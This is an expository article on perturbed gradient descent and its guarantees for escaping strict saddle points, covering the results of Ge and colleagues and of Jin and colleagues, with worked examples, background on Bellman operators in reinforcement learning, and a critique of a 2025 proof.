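# Escaping saddle points with perturbed gradient descent, and why the guarantees do not carry over to Bellman updates

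## Saddle points, gradient descent and Bellman updates

Gradient descent is the usual way to minimise a function of many variables, and it works by repeatedly taking a small step downhill. Cauchy proposed it in 1847, and some version of it still trains nearly every machine-learning model. It can stall at a saddle point, which is level like the top of a mountain pass but has lower ground right beside it. In the 2010s several groups proved that a little random noise moves gradient descent off such points quickly, as long as the function is smooth and curves strictly downward in some direction there. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act from rewards, often uses Bellman updates instead. These can also stall in bad places, but it is much less clear that noise helps, because a Bellman update does not in general go downhill on any fixed function.

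### Slope and curvature

Let f be a function that takes a list x of d numbers and returns a number. Its gradient ∇f(x) is the list of its d slopes at x, one for each coordinate. The gradient points in the direction of steepest ascent, and its norm (length) ‖∇f(x)‖ measures how steep f is at x. Gradient descent with step size η replaces x by x − η∇f(x). A stationary point is a point where the gradient is zero. The update does not change such a point, so the stationary points of f are the fixed points of gradient descent.

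The gradient is zero at both local minima and saddle points, but curvature can distinguish them. The Hessian ∇²f(x) is the d-by-d matrix of second derivatives. At every point it has a set of d perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions that the matrix only scales. The scaling factor, or eigenvalue, is the curvature of f along that direction. If the eigenvalue is positive, f bends upward along that direction, and if it is negative, f bends downward. If it is zero, the second derivatives don't determine which way f bends.

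A local minimum is a stationary point with no lower point in its immediate neighbourhood. A local maximum has no higher one, and a saddle point is a stationary point that is neither. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2019) defines a strict saddle point as a stationary point whose Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue. This definition includes local maxima that curve downward, because anyone minimising a function wants to escape those too. It excludes saddles such as the one at the origin of x²/2 − y⁴/4, where the eigenvalues are 1 and 0. The function decreases along y there, but its second derivative in that direction is zero. Some restriction of this sort is unavoidable because telling saddle points from local minima is NP-hard for smooth functions in general.

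Two constants limit how fast the gradient and the Hessian can change. A function f is ℓ-smooth if ‖∇f(x₁) − ∇f(x₂)‖ ≤ ℓ‖x₁ − x₂‖ for every pair of points. For a twice-differentiable function, this means that the curvature never exceeds ℓ in absolute value. The function is ρ-Hessian-Lipschitz if ‖∇²f(x₁) − ∇²f(x₂)‖ ≤ ρ‖x₁ − x₂‖ for every pair of points, where the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches a vector. Under the second condition, if the curvature in some direction is −c at one point, with c > 0, the curvature in that direction is negative at every point closer than c/ρ.

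Algorithms generally reach stationary points only approximately, so the theory uses a tolerance ε. An ε-first-order stationary point has gradient norm at most ε. A second-order stationary point has zero gradient and a Hessian with no negative eigenvalue. An ε-second-order stationary point has gradient norm at most ε and no Hessian eigenvalue below −√(ρε). The square root makes the units agree, because ρ times a gradient norm has the units of curvature squared. When every saddle point of f is strict, the second-order stationary points are exactly the local minima.

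### A function with two minima

An example is f(x, y) = x²/2 − y²/2 + y⁴/4, where x and y are now single numbers. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) uses this function, which comes from a textbook by Yurii Nesterov. Its gradient is (x, y³ − y), which is zero at the origin and at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The Hessian is diagonal with entries 1 and 3y² − 1. At y = ±1 both entries are positive, so both points are minima, with f = −0.25. At the origin, where f = 0, the entries are 1 and −1, so the origin is a strict saddle point.

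One step of size 0.1 turns x into 0.9x, and y into 1.1y − 0.1y³. Close to the saddle the cubic term is negligible, so at each step x shrinks by a tenth and y grows by about a tenth. Near any stationary point, a step of size η multiplies the displacement along a Hessian eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by roughly 1 − ηλ. These multipliers are the eigenvalues of the update's Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the new position with respect to the old one. A fixed point is unstable if some multiplier has magnitude above 1. This condition does not require a function to minimise, so it applies to any update rule, including Bellman updates.

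Gradient descent started at (1, 0) converges to the saddle because y stays at zero while x shrinks, but a run started at (1, 0.000001) does not converge there.

| Step | x | y | f | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 44 | 0.0097 | 0.00007 | 0.00005 | 0.0097 |
| 121 | below 0.00001 | 0.10 | −0.005 | 0.10 |
| 152 | below 0.00001 | 0.91 | −0.24 | 0.15 |

It takes about 120 steps for y to grow from a millionth to a tenth, and by then f has dropped only 0.005 below its value at the saddle, out of a possible 0.25. Nearly all the remaining drop happens in about thirty more steps, so a plot of f would show a long plateau and then a sudden drop. The number of steps needed to escape grows logarithmically as the starting point gets closer to the line y = 0, with a start ten times closer taking about 24 more steps.

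Gradient descent escapes unless it starts exactly on that line, and a line has no area, so a random start misses it with probability one. Lee and colleagues proved more generally that, for any strict saddle point and any constant step size below 1/ℓ, gradient descent from a random start has probability zero of converging to the saddle. Their theorem does not bound how long gradient descent takes to escape.

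### What the classical bound promises

The standard guarantee for gradient descent concerns the gradient alone. With step size 1/ℓ on an ℓ-smooth function, gradient descent reaches a point with gradient norm at most ε within

ℓ(f(x₀) − f*)/ε²

steps, where x₀ is the start and f* the lowest value of f. The argument is short. An ℓ-smooth function falls by at least ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2ℓ) in one such step. So as long as the gradient norm stays above ε, each step lowers f by more than ε²/(2ℓ), and f cannot fall by more than f(x₀) − f* altogether.

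This argument gives twice the number in the formula. Abbaszadehpeivasti, de Klerk and Zamani (2021) showed in *The exact worst-case convergence rate of the gradient method* that the true worst case is about 4/3 times ℓ(f(x₀) − f*)/ε², and they built a function of one variable that attains it. The formula as most papers quote it is therefore right up to a small factor. It became famous because it does not depend on the dimension d, so the bound is the same for ten variables as for ten million.

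It also doesn't show what kind of point the method has reached. In the example, every curvature is at most 2 in absolute value as long as y stays between −1 and 1, so ℓ = 2 there. For a start at (1, 0.000001) and ε = 0.01, the formula allows 15,000 steps of size 0.5. Gradient descent gets close to the saddle in seven of them, or in 44 of the smaller steps in the table. The point it reaches meets the first-order criterion, although the descent below the saddle has not begun. The same point fails the second-order criterion. In that region ρ = 6, so the tolerance for negative curvature is √0.06, or about 0.24, and the curvature along y is almost exactly −1.

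How often this happens in practice depends on how common saddles are. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, argued that saddles vastly outnumber local minima in high dimension. A minimum needs upward curvature in all d directions. If the signs of the curvatures were roughly independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, minima would become exponentially rare as d grows. For random Gaussian functions, the ratio of saddles to minima does grow exponentially with d. In these functions, stationary points with high values are almost always saddles, and the few local minima have values close to that of the global minimum. Dauphin and colleagues found qualitatively the same pattern in small neural networks trained on downsampled image data sets, where stationary points with higher error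 had a larger share of negative Hessian eigenvalues.

That evidence concerns which points exist and does not show that training runs get stuck at them. Lecturers at the University of Toronto teach that saddles are mostly not a bottleneck in practice, except when the initial weights are symmetric. Plateaus do occur, though. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) analyses deep networks that start from very small weights, stay near the saddle at the origin for a long time and then improve abruptly. That saddle need not be strict. In linear networks with one hidden layer, every stationary point of the squared error is a global minimum or a strict saddle, but deeper linear networks also have non-strict saddles, according to the review in *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025).

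People also cared about escaping saddles because, for some problems, doing so is enough to find a global minimum. *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2017) lists several problems in which every local minimum is a global one, including tensor decomposition, phase retrieval and matrix completion. The simplest case is finding the leading eigenvector v₁ of a symmetric matrix M with no negative eigenvalues, by choosing a vector x that makes xxᵀ as close to M as possible. The stationary points are zero and suitably scaled copies of the eigenvectors of M. If the largest eigenvalue of M is strictly larger than the second, the objective curves downward along v₁ at every stationary point except ±√λ₁v₁, which are the global minima. A method that reliably escapes strict saddles therefore solves the problem from any starting point.

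Ge and colleagues showed in 2015 that gradient descent with added noise escapes saddle points in a number of steps polynomial in the dimension. Jin and colleagues later reduced the number of steps to the classical bound for gradient descent times logarithmic factors.

### Values and the Bellman operator

In reinforcement learning, an agent in some state takes an action, collects a reward, and moves to a next state with probabilities that depend on the state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, and the value V(s) of a state s under a policy is the expected sum of discounted future rewards. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent on a grid that earns 1 on reaching a goal and nothing before that. A state d steps from the goal has value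 γᵈ. With γ = 0.9, a state three steps away has value 0.729, and the best policy takes the shortest path.

The value of a state is tied to the values of its neighbours: it equals the reward collected now plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The Bellman operator T turns this relation into a procedure. Given any table V of guesses, with one entry per state, it returns a new table with entries

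(TV)(s) = r(s) + γ · (average of V(s′) over the possible next states s′),

where r(s) is the expected reward in s under the policy. The true value function is the table that T leaves unchanged, its fixed point. A second version looks for the best policy instead of judging a given one. It works on a table Q with an entry for each pair of state and action, and it replaces the value of the next state by the largest Q(s′, a′) over the actions a′ available there. Its fixed point is the table of values under the best policy, and Q-learning takes its name from this table.

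Both versions are contractions, meaning that they bring any two tables closer together. The distance between tables V and V′ is their largest difference in any single entry. When T is applied to both tables, the rewards cancel, and the new difference in each entry is γ times an average of the old differences. The key step, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts it, is that an average never exceeds the largest number that goes into it, so the new distance is at most γ times the old one. The version with the maximum also needs the fact that the largest entries of two lists differ by no more than the largest difference between corresponding entries.

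T can have only one fixed point, because it would have to bring two fixed points closer together while leaving both unchanged. Repeatedly applying T also converges to this point from any starting table, by a theorem of Banach's that *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) applies to both operators. Suppose there is one state, with a reward of 1 at every step, and γ = 0.9. The true value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Starting from a guess of 0, repeated application of T gives 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, so the error falls from 10 to 9 to 8.1 to 7.29. In general, the error after k rounds is at most γᵏ times the initial error. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) use this in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* to show that reaching an accuracy of ε takes at most log(initial error/ε)/(1 − γ) rounds, however many states there are.

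Like the classical bound for gradient descent, this one does not depend on the size of the problem. It is a stronger guarantee, because repeated application of T converges to the unique fixed point from any starting point, whereas gradient descent may stop at any stationary point, including a bad one. Moving each entry only a fraction η of the way towards the output of T still shrinks the distance to the fixed point, to at most 1 − η(1 − γ) times its previous value at each step. With a full table and an exact operator, there is no analogue of a saddle point.

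The contraction argument covers tables and exact averages. Practical learners have neither, so the argument does not automatically extend to them. They rarely know the transition probabilities, so after observing a reward r and a next state s′ they move V(s) towards r + γV(s′), a target computed from their own current estimate. When there are too many states to list, a neural network replaces the table, and changing the value of one state also changes the values of others.

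Double Q-learning keeps two value estimates to avoid overestimating the value of actions. In *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning*, Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2021) describe how approximation errors in this method can create additional fixed points with suboptimal policies. They compare these fixed points to saddle points, but note that perturbed gradient descent does not apply directly because the Bellman update is not an exact gradient step. The comparison still raises the question of whether the noise that lets gradient descent escape a saddle point would also let a Bellman update escape a bad fixed point.

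## Adding noise at every step: Ge and colleagues, 2015

In large machine-learning problems, computing the exact gradient is rarely practical, because f is an average over a great many examples. Stochastic gradient descent instead estimates the gradient, usually from a few examples drawn at random, so its steps are noisy. This noise can help the method avoid saddle points. As Mertikopoulos, Hallak and colleagues recount in *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems* (2020), Pemantle, and later Brandière and Duflo, proved in the 1990s that the method has probability zero of converging to a saddle point whose Hessian has a negative eigenvalue and no zero eigenvalue. These theorems describe the limit of an infinitely long run and, like the result of Lee and colleagues on random starts, do not bound the time a run spends near the saddle before leaving.

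Ge, Huang and colleagues (2015) proved in *Escaping From Saddle Points* that stochastic gradient descent with a little extra noise gets close to a local minimum from any starting point, in a number of steps polynomial in the dimension and the required accuracy. They describe this as the first global guarantee for stochastic gradient descent on functions with exponentially many minima and saddles.

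### Every point must be one of three kinds

The definition of a strict saddle point is too weak to give a time bound. It requires a negative eigenvalue but not a large one, and it describes only the stationary point itself, whereas a run spends its time at points nearby. Ge and colleagues therefore put a condition on the whole space. A function is (α, γ, ε, δ)-strict saddle if every point x satisfies at least one of these:

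- the gradient norm at x is at least ε;
- the Hessian at x has an eigenvalue of −γ or lower;
- x lies within δ of a local minimum x*, and within 2δ of x* the function curves upward by at least α in every direction (it is α-strongly convex there).

In this definition and the rest of the discussion of Ge and colleagues, γ is a curvature, not the discount factor.

The function from the previous section, f(x, y) = x²/2 − y²/2 + y⁴/4, meets the condition with α = 0.92, γ = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1. The curvature along y is 3y² − 1, which is at most −0.5 where |y| ≤ 0.408 and at least 0.92 within 0.2 of either minimum. Outside the strip |y| ≤ 0.408 and the discs of radius 0.1 around the minima, the gradient norm is at least 0.1, and it reaches that value at points such as (0.1, 1).

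The condition rules out long flat stretches and saddles with only slight downward curvature. It also rules out minima that form a continuous valley, since the curvature along the valley floor is zero. For example, matrix completion is often posed as finding a matrix U such that UUᵀ fits the known entries, and multiplying U on the right by a rotation matrix leaves UUᵀ unchanged. The minima then form connected surfaces, so the function fails the third condition even if all its saddles are strict.

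### The algorithm and the guarantee

The algorithm assumes a source of stochastic gradients. Given x, the source returns a random vector g whose average is ∇f(x) and which never differs from ∇f(x) by more than some length q. The user picks a step size η and repeats three lines:

1. Ask for a stochastic gradient g at the current point x.
2. Draw a vector n uniformly from the unit sphere, so that n has length 1 and a random direction.
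3. Replace x by x − η(g + n).

The algorithm adds noise at every step, including on steep slopes and close to minima, so it doesn't need to test whether it is near a saddle. Since n has length 1 and no preferred direction, its variance along any single direction is 1/d.

On the two-minimum example, with exact gradients and η = 0.1, a run that starts exactly at the saddle receives a random push in y of about 0.07 at every step, and the effect of each push then grows by 10% per step. After ten steps, y is typically about 0.37 away from zero. The noiseless run that started at y = 0.000001 took about 120 steps to reach 0.1. But the noise continues after the run reaches a minimum, and the typical distance from the bottom settles at about 0.2. With η = 0.001 that distance is about 0.02, so making the step size 100 times smaller makes the distance about 10 times smaller.

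The main theorem has the same square root in it. Besides the strict saddle property, it assumes that |f| never exceeds some bound B, that f is ℓ-smooth and ρ-Hessian-Lipschitz, and that the errors of the stochastic gradients are at most q in length. There is then a ceiling η_max on the step size. For any failure probability ζ and any η below η_max/max{1, log(1/ζ)}, the algorithm runs for a number of steps of order

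log(1/ζ)/η²

and with probability at least 1 − ζ ends at a distance of order √(η log(1/(ηζ))) from some local minimum. Ignoring logarithms, a final distance of κ needs η of order κ² and therefore about 1/κ⁴ steps, so halving the distance costs sixteen times as many steps. A user who wants high accuracy would do better to shrink the step size once the run is near a minimum. Mertikopoulos and colleagues showed that with steps proportional to 1/nᵖ, for p up to 1, the expected squared distance to a minimum with strictly positive curvature falls at the same rate, 1/nᵖ.

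In the notation of *Escaping From Saddle Points*, "of order" leaves out every factor that does not involve η or ζ. These factors are polynomials in the dimension d, in B, ℓ, ρ and q, and in the inverses of α, γ, ε and δ. Jin and colleagues later gave the number of steps as d⁴ times a polynomial in the inverse accuracy. With a thousand variables, d⁴ is a trillion, and with a million it is 10²⁴. This is an upper bound, so actual runs may need far fewer steps, but it is too large to be a useful guarantee for a large neural network.

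### Three lemmas, one for each kind of point

The proof shows that the expected value of f falls by at least order η² per step, on average, as long as the run is not near a minimum. Since f lies between −B and B, this can continue for only about B/η² steps.

Where the gradient is large, this takes one line of algebra. For η up to 1/ℓ, smoothness gives an expected change in f of at most

−½η‖∇f(x)‖² + ½ℓη²(q² + 1),

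where the first term is the descent along the true gradient and the second is the damage done by the noise, whose total variance is at most q² + 1. If the gradient norm is at least C√η, the sum is at most −½η²(C² − ℓ(q² + 1)), so a large enough constant C makes f fall by order η² in expectation. Below C√η the noise can undo the descent, and the argument gives nothing.

When the gradient norm is below C√η, and η is small enough that C√η is less than ε, the strict saddle property leaves two possibilities. The first is that the point is within δ of a good minimum, in which case strong convexity implies that it is much closer, within C√η/α. Each further step then shrinks the squared distance to the minimum by a factor of about 1 − ηα and adds at most η²(q² + 1). These effects balance at a squared distance of η(q² + 1)/α, which is why the final distance is of order √η. The lemma for this case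 shows that, with high probability, a run that gets this close stays close for the remaining steps.

The other, harder case is a Hessian eigenvalue of −γ or lower. By the saddle lemma, the expected value of f then drops by order η within some number of steps, at most of order 1/η. The average decrease is again of order η² per step. Because f may rise at first, the lemma bounds the decrease only over all of these steps together.

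The theorem follows from these results. If a run had an even chance of staying away from every minimum for much longer than B/η² steps, the expected value of f would have to fall below −B, which is impossible. So in each block of about B/η² steps the run has at least an even chance of coming close to a minimum, and log(1/ζ) blocks reduce the chance of failure to ζ.

### Comparing the run with a run on a quadratic

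To prove the saddle lemma, Ge and colleagues replace f by a simpler function near the point x₀ where the episode begins. The replacement is the quadratic with the same value, gradient and Hessian at x₀:

f̃(x) = f(x₀) + ∇f(x₀)·(x − x₀) + ½(x − x₀)ᵀH(x − x₀), with H = ∇²f(x₀).

They then follow two runs from x₀ with the same random draws, the actual one on f and a hypothetical one on f̃. The hypothetical run is easy to analyse because its update is linear, and the actual run stays close to it for long enough.

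On the quadratic, the expected value of f̃ after k steps splits into two parts. One is the value on the average path, which is just gradient descent without noise and so never goes uphill. The other comes from the random spread around that path. Along a Hessian eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the noise n contributes a variance of

(η²/d) · (1 + (1 − ηλ)² + (1 − ηλ)⁴ + …), with k terms in the sum,

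and this changes the expected value of f̃ by λ/2 times the variance.

If λ is positive, the terms in the sum shrink. The sum stays below a fixed limit however long the run lasts, and the spread raises f̃ by about η/(4d) at most. All the upward-curving directions together raise it by about η/4 at most. If λ is −γ, the terms grow instead, because 1 + ηγ is greater than 1, and the change in f̃ is approximately

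−(η/(4d)) · (e^(2ηγk) − 1).

The fall along the direction of negative curvature is tiny at first, because only 1/d of the noise's variance lies in that direction. But it grows exponentially, while the rise in the other directions is capped. The exponential factor reaches d after ln(d)/(2ηγ) steps, and from then on the fall outweighs the rise. When the factor reaches 5d, 0.8/(ηγ) steps later, the net fall is about η. This gives the bound of order log(d)/(γη) on the length of an episode. Sampling noise in g adds to the spread in all directions and changes the constants, but the exponential fall still outweighs the rise.

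*Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) gives the same growth law as an exact identity for quadratics. Along a direction with curvature −γ, each step multiplies half the squared displacement from the saddle by (1 + ηγ)², and the noise adds η²/2 times its variance in that direction. A bound on how fast the Hessian changes is needed only to turn this identity into an escape time with an explicit dependence on dimension for functions that are not quadratic.

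The proof must still show that the true run behaves like the imaginary one. During an episode both runs move a distance of order √η from x₀, up to logarithmic factors. At distance r from x₀, the Hessian-Lipschitz condition limits the difference between the gradients of f and f̃ to ρr²/2, which here is of order η. Each step adds about η times this difference to the gap between the runs, and an episode has about 1/η steps, so the runs end up about η apart. The slope there is of order √η, so the error in the function value is of order η^1.5, which is smaller than the gain of order η when the step size is small enough. If all the constants were 1 and η were 0.0001, the error would be 1% of the gain.

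The constants are not 1, however, and some are polynomials in d. The step size must be small enough to overcome them, so η_max is one over a polynomial in d. Since the number of steps grows as 1/η², the final bound contains a high power of d. The calculation on the quadratic contributes only a logarithmic factor in d, and the polynomial factors come from comparing the quadratic with f. Jin and colleagues later avoided much of this dependence on d by studying how thin the set of starting points that leave gradient descent stuck is.

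The two runs also stay close only with high probability. When they drift apart, the assumption |f| ≤ B limits the effect on the expected value. This assumption is strong, since even x² violates it unless x is restricted to a bounded region.

### Why the noise must reach every direction

The argument uses only the noise along the eigenvector with negative curvature. Computing that eigenvector would require second derivatives, so the algorithm spreads the noise evenly over all directions, and only 1/d of the variance is useful. If the noise in the two-minimum example acted on x alone, y would stay at zero and the run would jitter around the saddle forever. Jin and colleagues state that the noise in their own method does not have to be Gaussian or spherical, but large values must be rare and the variance in every direction must stay above some positive level.

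The extra vector n is unnecessary if the sampling noise already in the stochastic gradients has enough variance along the escape direction at every saddle point. Jin and colleagues cite Daneshmand and colleagues (2018), who showed that if this variance is at least ν at all saddle points, a variant of stochastic gradient descent reaches an ε-second-order stationary point in about ν⁻⁴ε⁻⁵ steps with no added noise. In general ν is of order 1/d, which brings back a factor of d⁴.

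Sampling noise can also vanish where it is needed to move the weights. In a network with two or more layers, no bias terms and all weights at zero, the gradient on every training example is zero, so stochastic gradient descent does not move. Adding the vector n at every step prevents this, so the theorem's only assumption about the sampling noise is a limit on its size.

### Tensor decomposition

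Ge and colleagues wanted a guarantee for orthogonal tensor decomposition, a way of learning models with hidden variables. Suppose each observation y is a mixture s₁a₁ + … + s_d a_d, where the signs s_m are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the vectors a_m are perpendicular, of length 1 and unknown. The task is to recover the a_m from many observations. The covariance matrix of y doesn't help, because it is the identity whatever the a_m are. But the a_m can be recovered from the fourth moments, which determine a tensor, a four-dimensional array with d⁴ entries. This tensor is a sum of d pieces, one built from each a_m.

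The established approach guesses d unit vectors u₁, …, u_d, builds the array that they would generate, and minimises the sum of squared differences between that array and the true one. This is the reconstruction objective. Ge and colleagues replaced it by another function of the same guesses:

the sum, over all ordered pairs i ≠ j and all m, of (a_m·u_i)²(a_m·u_j)².

A term is positive when two guesses overlap with the same hidden vector a_m, so the total is zero only if no two guesses do. With d guesses for d hidden vectors, each guess must then equal a different hidden vector, up to sign. Their Theorem 11 states that this objective is strict saddle, with α = 1 and with γ, ε and δ each equal to one over a polynomial in d, and that its only local minima are these correct answers. There are 2ᵈ·d! of them, one for each choice of signs and order, and all are equally good.

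The case d = 2 can be checked by hand. If a₁ and a₂ are the coordinate axes and the guesses u₁ and u₂ point at angles θ and φ, the objective simplifies to 1 + cos 2θ · cos 2φ. It is zero when one guess lies along each axis. This happens at 2²·2! = 8 pairs of angles, where the curvature is 4 in both directions. When both guesses lie along the same axis, the value is 2 and the curvature is −4 in both directions. The only other stationary points have both guesses at 45 degrees to the axes. There the value is 1 and the curvatures are 4 and −4, so these points are strict saddles.

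The formula contains the unknown a_m, but an algorithm can estimate it from data. For unit vectors u and v, the sum over m of (a_m·u)²(a_m·v)² equals

½(1 + 2(u·v)² − the average of (y·u)²(y·v)² over observations y).

One observation therefore gives an unbiased estimate, and the learner never has to store the tensor, which would have a trillion entries for d = 1,000. Ge and colleagues describe the result as the first online algorithm for the problem with a global convergence guarantee. An online algorithm processes observations one at a time.

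The guesses must keep length 1, but the main theorem is about unconstrained functions. The version for constraints moves the point back onto the allowed set after each step, and its analysis uses only the part of the gradient that is tangent to that set. *Escaping From Saddle Points* points out that this tangent gradient may not be the gradient of any function, so the proof cannot treat it as one. The proof still measures progress by how far the objective falls.

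Ge and colleagues also ran a simulation with d = 10, for which the new objective has about 3.7 billion minima. Runs on the new objective, the one with the proven landscape, always converged within 10,000 iterations, while runs on the reconstruction objective sometimes did not. This was a single small synthetic problem, and it is unclear whether the failed runs had reached a poor local minimum or were only slow. The 10,000 iterations are also far fewer than a worst-case bound with a high power of d and large constants would suggest.

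## Adding noise only when the gradient is small: Jin and colleagues, 2017 and 2019

The d⁴ in Ge and colleagues' bound comes from the step size, which has to shrink as the dimension grows. In 2017 Jin and colleagues showed that gradient descent can escape strict saddle points with a step size of order 1/ℓ, the usual choice for plain gradient descent. Their algorithm uses exact gradients and adds a little noise only where the gradient is small. The number of steps then depends on the dimension only through a logarithm.

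### The 2017 algorithm

The user supplies ℓ, ρ, the tolerance ε, an acceptable failure probability δ, and an upper bound Δ on f(x₀) − f*. From these the algorithm computes a step size η, a gradient threshold g, a radius r, a waiting time T and a minimum drop F. (T is a number of steps here, not the Bellman operator.) At each step it does the following:

1. If the gradient norm at x is at most g, and more than T steps have passed since the last perturbation, save x and then move it to a point drawn uniformly from the ball of radius r around it.
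2. If exactly T steps have passed since the last perturbation, and f is not at least F lower than at the saved point, stop and return the saved point.
3. Replace x by x − η∇f(x).

On a steep slope only the third line has any effect, so the method is plain gradient descent there. The waiting time lets the small random displacement grow along a direction of negative curvature. The second line tests curvature indirectly, since the algorithm never computes a second derivative. If the saved point had a strongly negative Hessian eigenvalue, f would very probably have fallen by F within T steps, so if f has not fallen that far, the saved point is very probably an ε-second-order stationary point.

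On the two-minimum function, plain gradient descent started at (1, 0) converges to the saddle. Suppose we run the perturbed version from the same point with hand-picked values η = 0.1, g = 0.01, r = 0.001, T = 100 and F = 0.001. At step 44 the gradient norm drops below 0.01, and the random draw typically moves y about 0.0005 away from zero. That distance grows by about 10% per step and reaches 0.1 after about 56 steps, and y gets close to 1 or −1 about 30 steps later. By 100 steps after the draw, f has fallen by about 0.25, so the run continues. The next draw happens close to a minimum and lowers f by almost nothing, so the algorithm returns a point near (0, 1) or (0, −1) after about 250 steps in total. The first draw fails only if it puts y within about 0.000003 of zero, which happens with probability about 0.4%.

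### The guarantee

Theorem 3 of the 2017 paper assumes that f is ℓ-smooth and ρ-Hessian-Lipschitz and that ε ≤ ℓ²/ρ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm then returns an ε-second-order stationary point after a number of steps of order

ℓ(f(x₀) − f*)/ε² · log⁴(dℓΔ/(ε²δ)).

The first factor is the classical bound for reaching a small gradient. The condition on ε does not limit the result. For a larger ε, the tolerance √(ρε) exceeds ℓ. An ℓ-smooth function has no curvature below −ℓ, so any point with a small enough gradient is already an ε-second-order stationary point.

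Unlike the theorem of Ge and colleagues, this theorem does not require f to be bounded or to have the strict saddle property. Such a property can be stated as follows: every point has a gradient norm of at least θ, has a Hessian eigenvalue of −γ or lower, or lies within ζ of a local minimum. If f has this property, running the algorithm with ε equal to the smaller of θ and γ²/ρ gives a point within ζ of a local minimum.

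### Why an escape costs about as much as a descent

In 2019 Jin and colleagues gave a simpler proof for a variant that leaves out the stopping test. It uses η = 1/ℓ and a gradient threshold of ε, with

T = ιℓ/√(ρε) and F = √(ε³/ρ)/(50ι³),

where ι is a constant times log(dℓΔ/(ρεδ)). Suppose the algorithm perturbs a point where some eigenvalue is −√(ρε) or lower. Each step then multiplies a displacement in that direction by at least 1 + √(ρε)/ℓ, as long as the quadratic approximation holds. So ℓ/√(ρε) steps at least double the displacement, and T steps double it ι times. With high probability f ends at least F below its value at the perturbed point. The perturbation itself may have raised f by up to F/2, which leaves a net drop of at least F/2.

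Dividing F by T gives the average drop per step:

F/T = ε²/(50ℓι⁴).

An ordinary descent step where the gradient norm is at least ε lowers f by at least ε²/(2ℓ). The average decrease per step during an escape from a saddle point is also of order ε²/ℓ, apart from a factor of ι⁴. The dependence on ρ cancels because gentler downward curvature makes the escape slower, but f can also fall further before the curvature changes. Since f cannot fall by more than f(x₀) − f* in total, the bound on the number of steps is the classical bound times ι⁴, the fourth power of the logarithm.

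The bound therefore grows very slowly with dimension. With ℓ = ρ = Δ = 1 and ε = δ = 0.01, going from a thousand variables to a billion raises the logarithm in ι from 16.1 to 29.9. Since ι is proportional to this logarithm, ι⁴ becomes about 12 times larger, whereas a d⁴ bound would become 10²⁴ times larger.

But the constants are enormous. According to the 2019 proof, a single perturbation fails with probability at most

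ℓ√d/√(ρε) · ι² · 2^(8−ι),

and ι has to be large enough to keep the total failure probability over the whole run below δ. For the values above and a thousand variables, the smallest ι that works is about 83. The proof allows 400ℓΔι⁴/ε² steps, or about 2 × 10¹⁴, compared with 10,000 from the classical formula. So escape is almost free in the sense that its cost scales in nearly the same way as the cost of descent. The theorem does not give a realistic estimate of how long a run will take.

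### An attempt at better constants

In *Escaping Saddle Points via Curvature-Calibrated Perturbations*, Alpay and Alakkad (2025) set out to analyse a similar algorithm with every constant explicit. Their algorithm draws noise from a larger ball, of radius √(ε/ρ)/8, and then takes (8ℓ/√(ρε)) · log(16dM/δ) gradient steps after each draw, where M, about 128ℓΔ/ε², limits the number of escapes. For the same values and a thousand variables, their bound is about 3 × 10⁹ steps, which would be a large improvement.

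Their proof does not show that the run moves away from the saddle. The central lemma follows the displacement along the escape direction inside a region of radius √(ε/ρ)/4, where the proof's lower bound on growth is at most ε/(8ℓ) per step. The terms that may oppose this growth can be as large as 33ε/(64ℓ), about four times as much, so the inequality never guarantees growth. The largest of these terms comes from the small gradient at the saved point. The 2019 proof avoids this difficulty by following the difference between two runs, in which that gradient cancels.

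Even if the lemma held, the total would grow as 1/ε^2.5, worse than the 1/ε² of Jin and colleagues, because the lemma guarantees a drop of only ε²/(128ℓ) per escape. The stopping test also requires Hessian-vector products, so the method does not use gradients alone.

Alpay and Alakkad's experiments are not convincing either. They report that plain gradient descent from random starts needs more than 50,000 steps on the sum of x⁴ − x² over all coordinates. But that function splits into separate one-variable problems, and with a step size of 0.05, gradient descent solves each in about 100 steps even when it starts 0.001 from the saddle. The explicit constants in the 2019 proof, though large, remain more dependable.

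### Noise at every step, and noisy gradients

The main algorithm in the 2019 paper is simpler than either of the two above. At every step it replaces x by x − η(∇f(x) + ξ), where ξ is a fresh Gaussian vector with variance r²/d in each direction, so its typical length is r. The step size η is about 1/ℓ and r is about ε, up to logarithmic factors. By Theorem 13, with probability at least 1 − δ, the run visits an ε-second-order stationary point within the classical number of steps times logarithmic factors.

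Ge and colleagues' algorithm has the same form, but its noise always has length 1, which forces a tiny step size. Noise of length about ε is comparable to the smallest gradients that matter, so a step size close to 1/ℓ is safe.

The guarantee for this version is that it visits an ε-second-order stationary point, not that it returns one, because it has no test to recognise such a point. Jin and colleagues note that if the run is twice as long, half of its points are ε-second-order stationary, so a point picked at random from the run is ε-second-order stationary with at least constant probability.

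The same method works when the learner has only noisy estimates of the gradient. Let σ be the typical size of the error, and let L limit how fast the gradient on any single example can change from point to point, in the way that ℓ does for f. The number of steps is then the earlier bound multiplied by

N = 1 + min{σ²/ε² + L²/(ℓ√(ρε)), dσ²/ε²},

and the step size is about 1/(ℓN). For small ε the term σ²/ε² dominates the first expression, so the total is about 1/ε⁴ steps. This matches the known bound for stochastic gradient descent to reach a merely small gradient. If there is no finite L, only the second expression applies and the total is about d/ε⁴. With σ = 1, ε = 0.01 and a million variables, N is about 10⁴ in the first case and 10¹⁰ in the second.

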